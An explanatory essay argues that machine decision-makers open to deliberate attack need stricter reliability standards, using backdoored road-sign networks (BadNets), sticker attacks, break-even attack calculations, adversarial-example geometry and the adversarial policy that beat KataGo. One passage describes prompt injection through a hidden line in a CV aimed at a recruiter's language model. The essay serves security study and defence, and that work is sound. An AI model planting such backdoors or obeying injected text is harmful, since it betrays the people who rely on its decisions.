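# Adversarial exploitability of machine decision-makers as a reason to demand higher reliability

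## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

People who build and buy machines to read road signs, screen job applications, filter mail or act on written requests mostly judge them by how often they err in ordinary use. Adversarial exploitability, a separate property, is how easily and reliably someone can deliberately make a decision-maker, human or machine, err. Suppose a car's sign reader gets 99.9% of road signs right but misses any stop sign carrying a certain sticker. While nobody uses the sticker, the reader may well make fewer mistakes than a human driver, but anyone who learns about the sticker can make it miss any stop sign they choose, every time. Several writers on computer security have concluded from cases like this that a machine should meet a higher standard than comparing its error rate with a person's would suggest.

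This sign reader is invented, but its accuracy is realistic. On a German benchmark for recognising traffic signs, INI's *GTSRB results* list 99.71% for the best program and 98.84% for people, or about three mistakes in a thousand against twelve. The sticker also resembles one used in a real experiment. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort US road signs and planted a flaw in it by adding mislabelled pictures to its training data. The network classified 89.3% of unaltered signs correctly, against 90.0% for a network trained without those pictures, so a buyer who tested it on clean pictures would have had little reason to reject it. Yet it labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the researchers added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The same square had far less effect on the network without the planted flaw, whose average accuracy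 fell to 82.0%. *BadNets* shows that good results on clean pictures can hide a flaw, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Stickers can also mislead networks that nobody has sabotaged. Schneier, in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, described a 2017 study in which a network read a stop sign as a 45 mph sign.

### The argument and its early statements

Makers of autonomous vehicles have long compared their vehicles with human drivers. After a million driverless miles, the robotaxi company Cruise announced that its technology was safer on average than a human driver. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) cites this claim as typical of the industry.

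Richard Bejtlich objected to this kind of claim in *Are Self-Driving Cars Fatally Flawed?*, a September 2015 post on his security blog, TaoSecurity. He was responding to press reports that the researcher Jonathan Petit could use a device costing less than $60 to make a lidar unit (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) register obstacles that were not there. Bejtlich wrote that if self-driving cars are open to "an attack not found in driver-controlled cars", that is a problem for the idea that they are safer. He acknowledged that Petit had apparently tested one sensor and not a whole car, that the makers might already have compensated for the weakness, and that ordinary cars with automatic braking might share it.

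MIT Technology Review's *Hackers are the real obstacle for self-driving vehicles*, from about 2017, also complained that articles about autonomous driving ignored "active, adaptive, and malicious adversaries". A trade-press column from the same period, Dark Reading's *My Cybersecurity Predictions for 2018, Part 3*, rejected the reply that humans are not perfect either. It objected to "smart" cars mainly because of the loss of individual agency, but also because of the security holes they already had.

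None of these pieces sets the reasoning out in full. Stated as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows.

1. People can cause a machine's errors on demand, by choosing or altering what it receives.
2. Testers measure average error rates on ordinary inputs, with no attacker present.
3. People cannot cause human errors so cheaply, or else the records of human error already include the work of attackers.
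4. Attackers will act often enough to matter.

Conclusion: machines should meet a stricter standard than a comparison of average error rates would set.

The claim about errors on demand is more about control than frequency, because an attacker chooses when the error happens and which object it affects. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) tested in simulation how much that choice can matter, using malware that distorts a driving system's estimate of where nearby cars and pedestrians are heading. Distorting random objects at random times led to no accidents, and to emergency braking in 3 of 131 runs. When the malware chose the target and the timing, accidents followed in 299 of 568 runs and emergency braking in 640 of 851. The attacker in this study already had software running inside the car, which is much more access than an attack with a sticker requires.

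An average failure rate leaves attackers out because of the way testers measure it. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports a calculation by Smith that an automated car would have to drive 725,000 miles on representative roads, without incident or human help, before anyone could say with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver. For fatal crashes alone, the distance is 300 million miles. The calculation assumes that crashes happen randomly at a steady rate. If people crash once in every H miles, a machine no better than people has a chance of exp(−m/H) of covering m miles without a crash, and that chance drops below 1% when m passes about 4.6 times H. Smith's shorter distance thus corresponds to one human crash in roughly 157,000 miles. The calculation uses only the distance and the human crash rate, so if nobody attacks the car during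 those miles, the result doesn't show what would happen if somebody did. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about laboratory tests, where measuring error on held-out data (examples kept back from training) need not reveal failures under attack.

The claim about people has two versions, which rest on different facts. Defenders of the first have to show that deceiving a driver or a loan officer takes more effort, or works less dependably, than deceiving the machine that replaces them. Equal accuracy does not settle this, because two deciders with the same score can fail on different cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced a measure of whether people and networks make the same mistakes, warns that human-level accuracy "does not imply human-like decision making". Machine failures can also be hard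 to predict, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that people cannot always guess which inputs will look unfamiliar to a model. As evidence against the claim, Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors deceive human eyes.

The other version is about what crash statistics include, and it doesn't depend on people being hard to fool. Human drivers have always shared the road with vandals and fraudsters, so their statistics already include any crashes these people caused, for example by taking down a stop sign. If a machine is tested for a year on roads where nobody has yet tried to fool it, its record includes no such crashes.

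The claim that attackers will act is a prediction. MIT Technology Review acknowledged that there had been no reports of hostile hackers targeting self-driving vehicles, but considered this little reassurance because the first e-commerce sites of the 1990s initially had no malicious attackers either. It suggested that drivers put out of work by automation and bored teenagers might try.

### Errors, attacks and attackers

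The *average error rate*, written e, is the share of decisions a system gets wrong on ordinary inputs, when nobody is trying to cause errors. For the sign reader, e is 0.1%. Measuring it requires cases with known right answers, which can be hard to find. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that decision-makers who knew the right decision in every case would not need an algorithm. They use an approximation from training or test data, or look back later at how past decisions turned out. A single rate also combines missed stop signs with false reports of stop signs, which have very different consequences on a road.

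An *attack* is a deliberate choice or alteration of an input to cause a particular wrong decision. A loan applicant who learns how a scoring rule works and changes the application so that a mistaken refusal becomes a correct approval is not attacking the system, because the change improves the decision. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* separates such error correction from gaming, which makes decisions worse. An attack can be as simple as knocking over a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues remark that this defeats the sign reader every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

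*Adversarial example* is a narrower term for an input altered, often slightly, so that a machine misjudges it though a person usually would not. The stickered sign qualifies, unlike the fallen sign. Gilmer and colleagues apply the term more broadly, to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, requires a modified sample but doesn't mention what a person would see. Because the first definition already assumes that a person would usually judge the input correctly, a long list of adversarial examples cannot by itself prove that people are harder to fool. Proving that would require trying to fool people too.

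Two more rates describe attacks. The *attack share*, p, is the fraction of decisions that somebody attacks. The *attack success rate*, s, is the fraction of attacks that produce the wrong decision the attacker wants. If one in 10,000 signs the reader sees is a stop sign with the sticker, p is 0.01% and s is 100%. Together with e, these rates determine how many errors to expect in use.

Published attack success rates do not all use the same denominator. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports a 99.2% success rate for a road-sign network that has a planted flaw and reads 85% of clean signs correctly. It defines success as the share of this clean accuracy that the attack removes. An attack that cut accuracy from 85% to 42.5% would therefore score 50%, although the network would misread 57.5% of the altered signs.

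*Exploitability* covers both how reliably an attack works and how much it costs. Security engineers call this cost the attacker's work factor. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) write in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that perfect security is usually out of reach, and that the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it earns. They had full access to the code of machine-learning products with millions of users, and found that even adversaries who know every component seldom succeed at the first attempt. An attack that ends up with a high success rate may therefore have been expensive to develop, and a defender who notices the failed attempts has a chance to stop it.

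How much effort an attack takes depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker doesn't know the system's internal workings but may be able to feed it inputs and observe its outputs. A white-box attacker knows the internals. The attacker in *BadNets* had even more power because they trained the network. A success rate measured under one threat model is a poor guide to success under another, and a rate quoted without its threat model is hard to use.

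### Accidents and intent

In his TaoSecurity post, Bejtlich distinguishes safety, which protects people from natural, environmental and mindless threats, from security, which counters intelligent adversaries who adapt. Mud on a stop sign is a safety problem and the sticker is a security problem, even if the machine misreads the sign in the same way in both cases. Mud does not turn up more often at the junctions where it does most harm, and it does not change when the maker improves the software, so its past frequency is a fair guide to its future frequency. An *adaptive attacker*, by contrast, studies the defence and tries something else.

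Bejtlich suspected that carmakers had worked on safety far more than on security. The literature also separates the two. For example, Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks excludes flaws that arise without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The argument for stricter standards connects them, using a finding about security to draw a conclusion about how reliable a machine must be before people depend on it.

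### Stricter in what respect

People dispute the comparison with human drivers even when attackers are not considered. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, relayed the objection that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. He found the arguments on both sides compelling and pointed to a 2016 paper that calls for measures other than side-by-side comparison. "Higher reliability" can refer to at least three demands, and a machine could meet one while failing the others.

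One demand is that the machine have a much lower average error rate than people on ordinary inputs. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) favour systems "considerably safer" than today's, partly because the public may tolerate fewer accidents from an autonomous system than from a human operator. That reasoning does not depend on attackers. The maker of the sign reader could meet this demand by raising its accuracy on ordinary signs from 99.9% to 99.99%, even if the sticker still fooled it.

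Another is a separate limit on errors under attack, regardless of the average error rate. A regulator might require that no more than one in twenty attacks of a stated kind succeed. Researchers already have a roughly suitable measure, *robust accuracy*, which is the share of inputs that a system still judges correctly after a specified attack on each of them. The limit has to specify a threat model, and Evtimov and colleagues caution that a benchmark holds the attacker's abilities fixed when real attackers change theirs. Someone also has to choose the number. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends too much on the application.

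The remaining demand concerns where a system may be used, not its error rates. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, advised engineers not to use a large language model (LLM), the general-purpose kind of system behind chatbots, when a specialised one would do the job with less exposure to attack. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, went further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Prompt injection occurs when a language model treats text as an instruction although it appears in material the model was only supposed to read, such as a hidden line in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. David C doubts that developers will ever fully prevent this. Where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". Where an LLM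 is still used, he recommends limiting what it can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no access to tools that the strangers would not be allowed to use.

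## Why an average error rate leaves out an attacker

An average error rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the decision-maker. Suppose a malware detector catches 99.995% of all malicious programs but only 99% of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, a blog post from the machine learning security group AI Village, uses these two figures to illustrate how an average can hide a weak spot. Both can be true only if ransomware makes up no more than one in 200 of the malicious programs in the test. If criminals then send only ransomware, the share of malware that gets through rises from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold increase with no change to the detector.

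If inputs of kind i make up a share wᵢ of ordinary use, and the system errs on a fraction eᵢ of them, the average error rate e is the sum of wᵢ·eᵢ. Testers take the weights from ordinary use, but an attacker can put all the weight on the kind of input the system gets wrong most often, or introduce a kind that had no weight before. If one sign in a million in ordinary use were a stop sign with the sticker that always fools the sign reader, those signs would add only 0.0001 percentage points to e.

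### The break-even attack share

To include attackers, split the decisions into those that somebody attacks (the attack share, p) and the rest:

Expected harm per decision = (1 − p)·e·c_n + p·s·c_a

Here c_n is the harm from an ordinary error and c_a is the harm from an error that an attacker caused. The formula leaves out any harm from attacks that fail.

Suppose a human errs in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 5% of attacked ones, a machine errs in 0.01% of ordinary cases and 50% of attacked ones, and all errors are equally serious. With no attackers, the human makes 1,000 errors in a million decisions and the machine makes 100. If attackers target 2,000 of the million, the human makes 998 errors in ordinary cases and 100 in attacked ones, while the machine makes about 100 in ordinary cases and 1,000 in attacked ones. Both totals are close to 1,100, so attacks on about 0.2% of decisions erase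 the machine's tenfold advantage. If attackers target 1%, the machine makes about 5,100 errors and the human about 1,500.

Setting the two harms equal gives the break-even point for any figures. With H for the human and M for the machine,

p / (1 − p) = (e_H − e_M)·c_n / ((s_M − s_H)·c_a)

In the example this is 0.0009 / 0.45, or 0.002. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

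| Change to the example | Attack share at which the machine loses its advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| The machine makes no ordinary errors at all | 0.22% |
| An attacked error costs ten times as much as an ordinary one | 0.02% |
| Both ordinary error rates are ten times as high (1% and 0.1%) | 2.0% |
| Attacks on the machine succeed 10% of the time | 1.8% |
| Attacks succeed equally often against both | Never |

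Removing the machine's last ordinary errors hardly moves the break-even point, because so few remain. Cutting the attack success rate from 50% to 10% raises the break-even point about ninefold, provided the change doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. A buyer worried about attackers would therefore gain little by demanding a tenfold lower average error rate. The fourth row also shows that the absolute gap between the two error rates matters as well as their ratio. Where people already err often, a machine can make up for many successful attacks by avoiding ordinary mistakes.

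If attackers target the human and the machine equally often and succeed equally often against both, the attack terms cancel, and the machine makes fewer errors at any attack share below 100%. This calculation then gives no reason to hold the machine to a stricter standard. But the machine can lose its advantage if attackers target it more often. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against either, and attackers target 0.2% of the machine's decisions and none of the human's. The machine then makes about 1,100 errors per million decisions, compared with the human's 1,000.

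### Why the attack share moves

The attack share depends partly on the attack success rate, s. If an attack costs the attacker k and brings in g when it works, it is profitable on average when s·g is greater than k. Suppose k is $20 and g is $100. An attack on the human in the example brings in $5 on average, which is less than it costs, while an attack on the machine brings in $50. Attackers interested only in money will therefore attack the machine. If its makers cut the success rate by 70%, to 15%, an attack brings in only $15 on average, so these attackers stop and the harm from their attacks falls to zero.

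*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite their many weaknesses. Knowing a dog's name may get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. This reasoning applies to people who attack on a large scale for profit, but a vandal or someone with a grudge against a particular person may accept a loss.

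Defences and updates also affect the timing of attacks. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes attackers who pay a large sum up front to develop a way of exploiting a software flaw, then use it against many machines. Their income shrinks as users install repairs. If a fraction θ of N machines have the flaw and users repair them at rate λ, then N·θ·exp(−λt) machines are still open to attack at time t. The attackers have little reason to pay for a new method while the old one brings in enough. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), checked the idea against attack records from more than a million systems. An exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it, and the arrival of new exploits followed how often the software changed, not how long people had known about a flaw.

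On this model, attackers may ignore a known weakness for years and then exploit it in large numbers, especially since mass attackers, as Allodi and colleagues note, draw on a shared pool of tools. A period without attacks is therefore weak evidence that a weakness is harmless. The records concern conventional software flaws, not misread images or misjudged applications. But attackers face the same kinds of effort wherever they can develop a method once and reuse it, as with a sticker that works on every car with the same sign reader.

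A successful attack can also attract more attempts. In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith counted published attacks on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two computers use to verify each other's identity, and on its repaired successors. After a long quiet spell, one researcher published an attack in 1995, and four new attacks appeared in each of the next two years. These attackers were academics with an incentive to publish, so the pattern is better evidence of how people learn from a first successful attack than of what criminals do for money.

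### Cox's critique and the replies

Security planners have long estimated risk by multiplying three factors: the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage it would do. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, presents "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" as a widely used approach. The attack term above, p·s·c_a, has the same form, so objections to one apply to the other.

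*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008), a study of how US agencies decided which infrastructure to protect against terrorists, sets out the best-known objections to the formula. Cox wrote that it ignores correlations between its three factors, which are themselves subjective and ambiguous. The risks it gives for separate targets cannot be added to get a total, and ranking targets by score does not show how best to spend a budget.

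An attack success rate averaged over all conditions is misleading when attackers choose the conditions in which they are more likely to succeed. Suppose the sign reader misses 90% of stickered stop signs at night and 10% by day, and makes half of its decisions at night. A tester who averages the two rates reports that 50% of attacks succeed. If attackers target 0.2% of all decisions, the product predicts successful attacks on 0.1% of them. But attackers who know about the difference will act only at night, and will succeed on 0.18% of all decisions. The formula still holds if s means the fraction of real attacks that succeed, which here is 90%.

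Cox also objected to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents. He preferred a two-level calculation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best against that response. In the $20 example, a planner would ask whether attacking each design pays, instead of entering a value for p.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) works through cases in which direct estimates lead to bad decisions. In one, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both plans to 200,000 each. If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B, and the defender should defend fully against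 B. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences saves 576,000. The defender's estimate of B's chances was correct, but it left out what the attacker could learn before acting.

Another invented case is directly relevant to attack success rates. In it, a defender has a record of about 2,100 attacks of two types but does not know that only some of the attackers were skilled.

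| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as often as type A for either group, but the combined record makes A look four times as dangerous because mostly unskilled people have tried B. If the defender strengthens defences against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rates roughly double. A machine's record can mislead in the same way, because a low success rate among the attacks it has faced so far may reflect how few skilled attackers have tried.

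Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended probabilistic estimates against criticism from a National Research Council committee. Ezell and his colleagues accepted that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt to defensive measures, and they recommended game theory as an additional tool. But they held that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk, and that every probability, whether of an earthquake or an attack, depends on what the analyst currently knows. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on problems of realistic size.

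Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the counterexample, but it refutes only the claim that the formula ranks targets reliably. It does not show that a defender can never put a useful probability on an attack. Brown and Cox themselves calculate a 60% chance of plan B once they have specified what the attacker can find out, and they grant that analysts can model an attacker's future information. The remaining dispute is whether analysts should guess the probability or derive it from the attacker's options.

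Other work on terrorism risk combines the two approaches. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, treat attackers as people who observe weaknesses and change their plans, and use probabilities for whatever remains uncertain. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* mixes game theory with risk analysis without requiring both sides to have the same knowledge.

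The break-even calculation gives the attack share at which the ranking of human and machine would change. Most of this criticism does not apply to it, because it does not predict p. Choosing between the two still requires some idea of how large p might become. For such choices, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the probabilities the defender cannot rule out. In the human and machine example, if p cannot exceed 0.1%, the worst case is about 600 errors per million for the machine and 1,050 for the human, so the rule selects the machine. If p could reach 1%, the rule selects the human. Under this rule, the defender has to estimate the upper limit of the attack share instead of its likely value, which may be no easier.

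### The unequal histories of human and machine records

People comparing a machine with a human usually have a recorded error rate for each, but the two records may cover different amounts of attack. If attackers targeted 0.2% of the human's decisions in the example while errors were being recorded, the human's recorded rate is 0.11%, not 0.10%. If nobody had yet attacked the machine, its recorded rate is 0.01%, and it appears to have an elevenfold advantage. That advantage disappears once attackers target the machine as often as they target the human.

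A new system can build up its record before attackers start exploiting it, and the best evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, including operating systems and web browsers, and recorded when each exploitable flaw became public. In 431 releases (62%), the first flaw took longer to appear after release than the second took to appear after the first, although one would expect people to find the easy flaws quickly and later ones more slowly. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. Clark and colleagues call this early period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the product.

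If flaws were found at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases, so 62% is modestly above chance. It is more surprising if discoveries are expected to slow down over time. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study's median ratios of first wait to second are hard to reconcile. They are 1.54 overall, but 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source ones. The study also tracks when flaws were publicly reported, not when attacks occurred, and a new release may have few users at first, which gives people less reason to study it.

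The claim is more plausible for a self-driving car, which is a new kind of target, than for a spam filter or a fraud detector, which takes over a job in which attackers are already active. The record of such a filter or detector includes attacks from the first day, though at first they are mostly designed to get past its predecessor. The honeymoon may also be short for a machine built from parts that attackers already know. Clark and colleagues found that releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons than those built on new code.

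Human error records can also leave out attacks. Crash statistics may capture sabotage, but other records can miss deception. A lender's books show that a borrower defaulted, but not necessarily that the borrower deceived the loan officer. An employer who hires someone with an invented degree may never record an error. When deception goes undetected, the human record omits attacks just as the machine's does, and the true human error rate is higher than the recorded one. If people have rarely attacked the human decision-makers in some job, their record contains little sabotage and the human figure needs almost no correction, though the machine is still untested against attack.

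To test the claim, researchers would need records that separate attacked decisions from ordinary ones for both humans and machines, and that count failed attacks as well as successful ones. They could then track error rates from the day a machine enters service. If the honeymoon account is right, attackers should cause more errors as they become familiar with the machine, while ordinary errors stay level or fall. A rise in total errors would not be enough evidence, because models also become less accurate when the world changes, as AI Village points out. Researchers could also study organisations that introduce a machine at some sites before others, to see whether attackers concentrate on the machine and leave the remaining human deciders alone.

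Such a study could be fairly small. If investigators examine about 1,500 randomly chosen decisions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that the attack share was below 0.2% during the sampled period, provided they would have recognised an attack. They would need roughly 15,000 decisions to rule out 0.02%, the break-even share if errors caused by attacks do ten times as much harm. Either sample is far less data than the millions of miles needed to compare crash rates. But the study measures the attack share only for that period, and the share can change as soon as someone finds an attack worth making.

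## How ordinary error and error under attack are related

The break-even calculation treats the average error rate, e, and the attack success rate, s, as separate quantities. If cutting e also cut s, a buyer could get security by asking for better ordinary accuracy. How much a lower e helps depends on the attacker's method. An attacker who submits ordinary inputs at random until the machine misjudges one needs 1/e attempts on average, so reducing e from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the average from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. An attacker who starts from a particular input and searches for an error close to it can succeed in far fewer attempts, and the same reduction in e may barely slow them down.

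### The distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a simple geometric model to relate a program's mistakes on noisy pictures to the smallest change an attacker needs. A program stores a picture as a list of numbers, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose a flat boundary separates the points the program judges correctly from those it gets wrong, and a picture lies on the correct side at distance d from the boundary.

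Now add random noise, so that every number in the picture shifts by an independent amount drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Most of the noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary and does no harm. Only the movement straight towards the boundary matters, and this also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The program errs when that movement exceeds d, so its error rate on noisy copies of the picture is

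μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the program errs on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. At an error rate of one in a million, the distance is 4.75σ, and at one in a billion it is 6.0σ. Going from 1% to one in a billion makes the program ten million times more reliable in noise, but the attacker's change only has to be about 2.6 times as large. Doubling the distance from 2.33σ requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000, and doubling it again requires an error rate below one in 10²⁰.

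The attacker has this advantage because noise spreads over every dimension, while the attacker moves directly toward the nearest error. Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each picture is 3,072 numbers, and a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original. The attacker's picture is more than 20 times closer. If the numbers run from 0 for dark to 1 for bright, spreading a change of 0.23 evenly over the picture alters each number by about 0.004, or one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

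The same disproportion appears without any geometry. Suppose a payment goes through only if three independent checks all approve it, and each check misses 1% of honest mistakes. All three will miss only one in a million of these mistakes, 10,000 times fewer than a single check would. Fooling three checks instead of one may take an attacker three times the work, but it won't take 10,000 times the work, and a trick that fools all three at once takes no extra work.

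Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the error closest to the original picture. For most pictures, the closest error they could find was about as far away as a flat boundary would predict. The changes that fool these networks are therefore about as small as their error rates in noise would lead one to expect.

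Some results did not fit the formula. In a network trained on attacked pictures, errors were farther away than the formula predicted. A similar network for handwritten digits resisted small changes better but did no better in noise. The formula also depends on which mistake one counts. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, from which the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. A search found one at 0.189, but when any wrong label counted, the nearest error found was at 0.024.

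For the noisy copies themselves, no approximation is needed. A theorem shows that at least half of them lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary, and that a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. The five networks in the study were already close to this limit, so their makers could move errors farther from noisy pictures only by getting the networks to make fewer mistakes in noise. This is hard to do, and one network trained on noisy pictures got 99.9% of them right in training but only 77.5% of new noisy ones.

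The rate μ describes noisy copies of one picture and is a different quantity from e. A buyer who learns that the sign reader's accuracy on ordinary signs has risen from 99.9% to 99.99% learns nothing directly about μ or d. Distance is also the wrong measure of cost for some attacks. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, so the altered picture may be far from the original in this space, but the sticker costs the attacker almost nothing.

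### Errors in many dimensions

Other researchers have proved limits that hold for every possible classifier, though only for artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a larger sphere around it, of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but a deliberate search still found errors on the spheres. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

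Their theorem explains why even rare errors can be close to almost every point on a sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A classifier's errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole, but even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For 1% errors, this bound is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000.

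The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, and one network in the study, which had a simple design well suited to spheres, became perfect after training on 50 million points. When trained on only a million points, a network of the same design made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but most of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong. The errors in the coefficients cancelled out on typical points, but an attacker could choose points where they did not and make the network fail.

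In another run, the researchers started this network from a perfect position and then trained it as usual. Its average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell, while its worst-case loss rose sharply. After 1,000 steps, a search could find errors again. At least in this artificial task, training for average performance made the network easier to attack.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved a similar result for random strings of n bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. For any classifier that errs on 1% of such strings, an attacker who can change about 1.17√n bits in each string can raise the error rate to 50%, and one who can change about 2.34√n bits can raise it to 99%. In a string of 10,000 bits, these are 117 bits (1.2%) and 234 bits (2.3%).

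The figure of 1.17 comes from the same normal distribution as before. The errors are hardest to reach if they are all the strings with unusually many ones. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the top 1% of strings begins 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n bits, above the mean. By the same calculation, if a classifier errs on one string in a billion, the attacker has to change about 300 bits of 10,000 instead of 117.

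Real pictures are neither spheres nor random strings, and Diochnos and colleagues state that their results do not cover real pictures. Gilmer and colleagues applied their reasoning to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found much more room for improvement. A network they trained misread 0.7% of digits, and its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits and lies 6.59 away on average. On this data, a maker could in principle push errors about five times farther away without reducing the average error rate.

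*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls the sphere theorem "a warning about geometry" and expresses doubt that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. Accuracy can also help a defender. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a method for converting an accurate classifier into a provably robust one, although the result withstands smaller changes than the best possible classifier would. The theorems show that errors can lie close to nearly every input even when the error rate is very low. A low rate therefore cannot rule out an attack by itself, though the theorems do not show that attackers must succeed.

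### The attacks on KataGo

If great skill in ordinary play made a program secure against attack, we would probably see it in the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The best programs play far better than any human, and they learn by playing against themselves, which should expose weaknesses an opponent could use.

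In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They allowed this attacker to run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but not to look inside the network.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new match. Repeating the training against the repaired program produced an attacker that used a different method. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then encircles the surrounding stones and captures them.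 KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

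The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it can beat KataGo, which beats professionals, by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players then used the method against other leading programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

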